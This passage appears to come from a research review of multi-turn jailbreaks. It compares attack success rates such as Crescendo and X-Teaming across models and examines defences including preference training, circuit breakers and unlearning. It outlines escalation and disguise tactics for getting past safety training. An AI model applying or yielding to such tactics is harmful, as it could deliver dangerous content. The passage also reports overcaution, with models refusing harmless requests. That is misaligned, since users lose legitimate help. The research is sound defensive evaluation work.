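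Loose test conditions can also hide real differences between targets. Chain of Attack, with its own budget and judge, succeeded 81.1% of the time against GPT-5 and 83.7% against Llama 3 8B. When both the budget and the judge were controlled, the rates were 11.3% and 34.6%. GPT-5 was the most resistant of the four targets to every attack, with or without the controls.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger comparison of 21 models, using one judge and a controlled budget throughout. The table shows eight of these models.

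| Target model | Weights | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | Open | 87.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Closed | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 21.4% | 0.6% |

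The 21 models ranked in a similar order under both attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is the best evidence that the large differences between models are real. The ranking also agrees with Cisco's finding that the Claude models were much more resistant than Gemini 3 Pro.

The sizes of the differences are less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about ten times as often under Crescendo as under X-Teaming, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast ranked in the opposite order under the two attacks. With 159 requests, each rate has a margin of error of up to eight percentage points. Zhang and colleagues warn that results for closed models may partly reflect filters around the model, and that their framework doesn't measure safety in absolute terms.

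### What a fair comparison holds constant

A fair comparison between models requires the same requests, attacker, number of attempts and judge for every model. Measuring the multi-turn gap also requires testing those requests both as single messages and as conversations, and giving the single-message attacker as many calls to the target model as the conversation has turns.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close to meeting this last condition. Its multi-turn attacks get one attempt per request and at most five turns, and the researchers adjusted the single-turn attacks to make roughly the same number of calls to the target. One of the single-turn attacks can revise its message up to five times, but the target has no memory of the earlier versions. Comparing this attack with a five-turn conversation helps separate the effect of the target's memory of the conversation from the effect of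 the attacker learning from refusals.

Researchers should check the judge against human labels for each model and each harm category, because a single overall accuracy figure would hide errors like those of the GPT judge in *MultiBreak*. They also need to report the settings that change a model's behaviour, such as reasoning, the system prompt and any outside filters. To compare categories, they need enough requests in each one and a judge that is equally strict in all of them.

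Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and call for researchers to fix the number of attempts before testing begins, so that they can't choose the number that gives the most striking result. They avoid comparing results across papers whose methods differ enough to change what is being measured. Chouldechova and colleagues go further and argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on invalid comparisons.

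Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 21 models meets most of these conditions for multi-turn success rates, but it has no single-message test, so it can't be used to measure the multi-turn gap. For harm categories, the MLCommons benchmark used the same group of judges for plain and disguised versions of the same requests, but it didn't test them as conversations.

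## Why do some training recipes leave a wider gap than others?

Training a model on conversations that closely resemble an attack can almost completely stop that attack from working, whereas a defence built from single messages left one multi-turn attack working more than half the time. Both results come from experiments that changed a model's training and then tested the same attack on it. Other common explanations, such as how highly a developer prioritises safety or how much safety training it does, come from comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

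### What developers write about safety

Chang and colleagues link the gaps of about 70 points at Meta, Alibaba and Mistral to a preference for releasing capable models and leaving safety to whoever deploys them, and the narrower gaps at Google and OpenAI to a stronger emphasis on safety. They base this on what the companies wrote about their models. Meta tells developers that they are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", Mistral warns that its model has no moderation mechanisms, and Google describes "rigorous safety protocols". Chang and colleagues also suggest that Alibaba's Qwen models are easier to mislead with a request that poses as research or fiction because Alibaba tunes them to be helpful on a wide range of subjects.

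The developers' documents match the results fairly well. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security in their technical reports, and their models were three of the four most vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. The fourth was Meta's, although Meta, like Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, described steps to make malicious retraining less likely.

However, a technical report is weak evidence of how a developer trained a model, and Chang and colleagues present the link as an inference. Their reasoning is partly circular, because their main evidence that Google invested in safety training that carries across conversations is that Gemma-3-1B did well in conversations. The explanation also fits poorly with Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which was the second most vulnerable model in Cisco's next study. Cisco has since abandoned the explanation.

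### The early Llama models

Panfilov and colleagues have indirect evidence that the amount of safety training matters. Among their 29 target models, the more capable ones were generally harder to jailbreak. But the earliest Llama models in the study, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, resisted much better than their exam scores predicted, even against far more capable attackers. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

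The researchers suggest a different cause for each Llama generation. The Llama 2 models refuse too readily, sometimes turning down harmless requests. Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to resist. That may have protected it against the kinds of attack in the study without making it robust in general.

Neither suggestion has been tested, because Meta has not published how much safety training each model received. The study also used mostly single-message attacks, so the exceptions are weak evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks. Every target received Llama 2's system prompt, which may have suited the Llama 2 models better than the others.

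Llama 3 8B, an exception in Panfilov and colleagues' tests, did much worse against attackers who persisted over a conversation. Human testers in the MHJ study often got past it even when it had extra defences. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated the gradual-escalation attack Crescendo and succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the unmodified model.

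### Training on conversations

Jiang and colleagues tested the more specific explanation that safety training includes too few conversations with a hidden harmful purpose. They built a training set, Red Queen Guard, to defend against their own Red Queen attack and used it to retrain three sizes of Llama 3.1.

The set has 11,200 preference pairs. Each pair contains a conversation and two replies to its last message, one marked as better. The conversations had all jailbroken Llama 3.1 70B, and its harmful reply served as the worse one. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the better reply, a refusal that explained why the action was illegal. It was told that the user seemed to want a harmful plan, so it did not have to detect the hidden purpose itself.

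The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. For each pair it reduces this quantity, the loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

Here Δ is the change in the log-probability of a reply since training began, β is a constant the researchers choose, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. When β times the bracket reaches 3, the loss falls to about 0.05. All the probabilities depend on the conversation so far, so the model learns how to reply after a particular kind of conversation.

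The table gives the attack success rate before and after training, averaged over conversations of three to five turns, and the score on the MMLU-Pro exam.

| Model | Training data | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Red Queen Guard | 19.8% | 1.2% | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Red Queen Guard | 37.9% | 1.3% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Red Queen Guard and HH-RLHF | 37.9% | 26.0% | 55.1 | 55.0 |
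| Llama 3.1 405B | Red Queen Guard | 50.2% | 0.1% | 64.5 | 64.2 |

Red Queen Guard alone removed about 97% of the successful attacks on the 70B model without lowering its exam score. With 11,500 pairs added from HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human judgments about assistant replies, the training removed only about 31%.

Jiang and colleagues give two possible reasons. The people who made the HH-RLHF judgments relied on their own intuitions rather than a consistent idea of safety, and the two sets may train the model toward conflicting behavior. The result shows that examples that all trained the same behavior worked much better than a mixture, which matters for developers because their preference data normally serves many purposes at once. It doesn't show that single messages diluted the effect of multi-turn examples, since HH-RLHF also contains conversations. The researchers ran the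 mixture on only one model size and did not report a run with HH-RLHF alone.

### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

The Red Queen Guard results show that the models learned to recognise a particular set of stories. The training set has 20 conversations for each combination of the 40 invented scenarios and 14 harm categories, so each scenario appears 280 times. The 5,539 test conversations were not in the training set, but they used the same 40 scenarios. The harmful actions also overlapped, because there are only 1,400 of them and each appeared in training eight times on average.

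The test therefore can't show how the models would handle a new scenario, or an attacker who changes the story after reading a reply. It also doesn't show whether the models became too suspicious. Every preferred reply in the set was a refusal, and the researchers checked for side effects with an exam and a general test of following instructions, but not with harmless conversations that resemble the attack, such as a police officer asking for advice about a real case.

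Anthropic has found a similarly narrow improvement in another area of alignment training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases like those in one of their misbehaviour tests. The models improved on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. The study wasn't about jailbreaks, so it is only an analogy, but it is a good reason to test any defence against multi-turn jailbreaks on attacks unlike its training data.

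*ShallowDefend* (2026) points out that some multi-turn defences use a classifier's verdict as the training reward, so the model also learns the classifier's mistakes. If the same kind of classifier then scores the test, the results won't show those mistakes. This is a serious concern because Llama Guard missed many harmful replies in the Red Queen study. *ShallowDefend* also tests its own defence only against fixed scripts, and lists adaptive attackers as an open problem.

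Some researchers are trying to defend models against multi-turn attacks without training on conversations. *TRACE* (2026) trains on pairs of replies to single messages, changing the training objective rather than the data, and then tests the model against multi-turn attacks. If this approach works, a lack of conversations in the training data can't fully explain wide gaps.

### Escalating conversations resemble harmless ones inside the model

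A language model converts each token of text into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before predicting the next token. These lists are the model's internal representation of the text, and researchers can train a small classifier to detect properties such as harmfulness from them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used this method to investigate why circuit breakers, one of the four defences in the MHJ study, work much better against single-message attacks than against multi-turn ones. They compared the original Llama 3 8B with a version that had circuit breakers.

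Circuit-breaker training starts from two sets of examples, one harmful and one harmless. On the harmless set, it keeps the model's representations as they were. On the harmful set, it reduces this loss:

loss = max(0, cos(original representation, new representation))

The cosine between two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training lowers the cosine between the model's representations of harmful text and the original ones until the new representations no longer support a harmful answer. When someone then asks directly for harmful content, the model refuses or produces nonsense.

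The developers of circuit breakers reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not covered in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that circuit breakers reduced the success rate of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, only from 64.2% to 54.2%. They ran about 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns and ten retries per attempt. Human testers in the MHJ study also succeeded on about half of their requests to the model with circuit breakers.

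Safety training may widen the multi-turn gap even while making a model safer. Circuit breakers cut multi-turn attack success by ten points, so the gap grew if they cut single-turn success by more. Some of the widest gaps may therefore result from developers' hard work on single-message attacks rather than from neglect of safety.

To see what happens inside the model, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,800 single-message exchanges, half harmful and half harmless. It labelled unseen examples with more than 99% accuracy. They then wrote five successful Crescendo conversations by hand and applied the classifier to the final, harmful reply of each, varying only the text before it.

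The classifier labelled much more of the reply as harmful when it followed a plain harmful request than when it followed the full conversation. The share usually dropped sharply once the researchers included one earlier exchange, and tended to keep falling as they added more. By the end of the conversation, the model represented most of the reply as it represents harmless text.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then looked for which part of the conversation was responsible. Putting the whole exchange into a single user message made almost no difference, so the model doesn't seem to give its own earlier replies special weight. This agrees with Ha and colleagues' finding that a condensed conversation often works about as well as the original. Hiding the earlier replies while the model processed the last reply raised the harmful share in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the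 user's messages probably mattered more.

One explanation is that no single message in a multi-turn jailbreak is openly harmful, so the model's representations stay close to those of harmless text and neither ordinary refusals nor circuit breakers activate. If so, a defence trained only on single messages will miss much of the harm in conversations.

The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting some other difference between its training examples and the Crescendo replies. The evidence also comes from five conversations, one attack method and two versions of one small model from 2024. All five attacks succeeded, so the study can't compare them with conversations the model resisted. The results offer a plausible reason why defences built on single messages fail, but they can't explain why one developer's models have wider gaps than another's.

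### Other single-message defences in the MHJ study

Safety behaviour may also be concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. *ShallowDefend* summarises research showing that attackers can defeat a refusal by getting the reply to start with agreement, or by retraining the model so that those early tokens change. A conversation that escalates gradually could have a similar effect, because the model has been agreeing for several turns before the harmful request, but that research doesn't test this.

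One proposed remedy is to train models to refuse at any point in a reply, even after a harmful start. The MHJ study included a defence of this type, DERTA, and human testers still succeeded on more than three quarters of requests, so being able to refuse late did not help much if the model didn't recognise the harm.

Li and colleagues also tested machine unlearning, a defence that tries to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to withhold it. Unlearning made the knowledge harder to reach, but some of it remained. Testers with no technical biosecurity background spent 240 hours in total trying to recover answers to 43 questions about biology that could help someone cause harm. Their success rate was 39.6 percentage points above that of the best of six automated attacks and 25.6 points above that of all six combined. Human testers still succeeded less often against unlearning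 than against any of the four defences on HarmBench requests.

### Defences protect some harm categories more than others

*MultiBreak* tested two defences built for conversations, and both did much better against its scripted conversations than circuit breakers had against Crescendo. X-Boundary retrains the model with a method related to circuit breakers, but its training data include multi-turn attacks. NBF-LLM filters messages from outside the model as the conversation develops.

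| Target model | No defence | X-Boundary | NBF-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 18.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.0% | not possible | 19.4% |

X-Boundary needs access to the model's weights, so it could not be used on GPT-4.1 mini. The 44-point drop on Llama 3.1 8B is much larger than the ten-point drop from circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B. This fits the idea that conversations in the training data matter. But *MultiBreak*'s attacks follow fixed scripts while Crescendo adapts to each reply, so the choice of attack may account for much of the difference.

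The protection varied by harm category. Cyber intrusion was one of the easiest categories to jailbreak without a defence and one of the hardest with either defence in place. Weapons and fraud were also among the best protected. Jailbreaks still succeeded most often for high-risk advice, adult content and harmful speech.

*MultiBreak* does not explain the pattern. One possibility is that requests for malware or weapons look quite different from ordinary requests, so a defence can learn to block them without blocking much else. Blocking harmful requests for medical or financial advice is harder, because models are meant to give such advice and automated judges often disagree about it. The breakdown covers only broad categories and ranks them without giving their success rates.

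Circuit breakers also had uneven effects across the ten goals in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test. Attack success fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions on making an incendiary weapon and from 68.8% to 38.5% for text promoting self-harm. It hardly changed for hate speech (76.5% to 72.2%) and rose for illegal firearm modification (52.9% to 62.5%). With at most 20 attempts per goal, only the drop for incendiary weapons is clearly larger than chance would produce. A developer that measures only a defence's average effect could miss a category where it barely helps.

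### Refusals that keep the conversation going

Models also differ in how they refuse, which may affect what happens in the next turn. *MultiBreak* describes Llama 3.1 8B as giving short, flat refusals and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as consistently explaining why it won't help. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-8B rarely refuse outright and often give a warning, then offer related help. The DeepSeek model sometimes mixes disclaimers with harmful advice.

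These styles match the human labels in the same study, where people judged fewer replies harmful for Gemini and Llama than for the other three models. An attacker can build on a partial answer in the next message, but not on a flat refusal. The pattern is also consistent with Chang and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen's helpfulness makes it vulnerable.

The five models compared also differ in many other ways, and the researchers described the refusal styles after seeing the results. A better test would retrain one model to refuse in different styles and run the same conversations on each version.

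### Models that behave alike fail alike

If training explains how vulnerable a model is, models with similar training should fail at similar rates. Too little is published about training to test this directly, but researchers can compare how models behave. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compares the behavior of 82 models from 24 providers.

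The method sends every model the same messages and uses another program to convert each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two models is the typical difference between their lists across all the messages. To predict how often a new model will fail, the method uses the known failure rates of the closest models. It can also combine that prediction with the new model's own results on the few messages it has answered.

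The test repeatedly split 79 models into 50 treated as known and 29 treated as new. With five messages per new model, the combined prediction was more accurate than using the average for other models from the same provider. With ten messages, it identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25. With 50, the score was 0.94, but by then the prediction relied mostly on the new model's own failures.

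This counts against explanations based only on the developer, because a model's behaviour was a better guide to its vulnerability than its provider. When the researchers grouped the models by behaviour, models from different companies ended up together. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini were grouped with reasoning models from Nvidia and Alibaba. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which almost never failed, was in a group of three with models from Inflection and Z.ai. However, the boundaries between the groups were weak, and 67 of the 82 models were in a single group.

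Replies to harmless messages predicted vulnerability about as well as replies to harmful messages from a typical category. Helm and colleagues take this to mean that the method detects a general tendency in how a model responds rather than a weakness in one subject. However, the harmless messages came from a set of jailbreak attempts, so they may not resemble everyday questions.

The study's main limitation for explaining the multi-turn gap is that it contains no conversations. It tested models on the final turns of *MultiBreak* conversations, sent on their own, so its method predicts how often a model fails on single messages. Models with the same single-turn failure rate can differ widely in conversation, as Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b did in Cisco's test. The method also doesn't show why models behave similarly, which could be because they had similar training data or methods, or because one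 learned from another's output.

Helm and colleagues also tested whether a defence that works for one model works for similar ones. The defence places a single example of a refused request before each user message. Examples chosen for the most similar model reduced attack success by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 points for examples chosen for another model from the same provider. Under a stricter judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so the advantage was small. The defence also reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 73% to 41% among the models that the researchers used to choose the examples. Much of the apparent safety came from refusing more requests of all kinds, which may also explain Llama 2's resistance.

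A separate experiment tested Google's Gemma 3 4B with 100 system prompts typical of real products. The model's attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, although its training was the same. That 57-point range is larger than many of the differences between developers that training is supposed to explain. Comparisons of training recipes should therefore use the same system prompt for every model, and preferably be repeated with several prompts.
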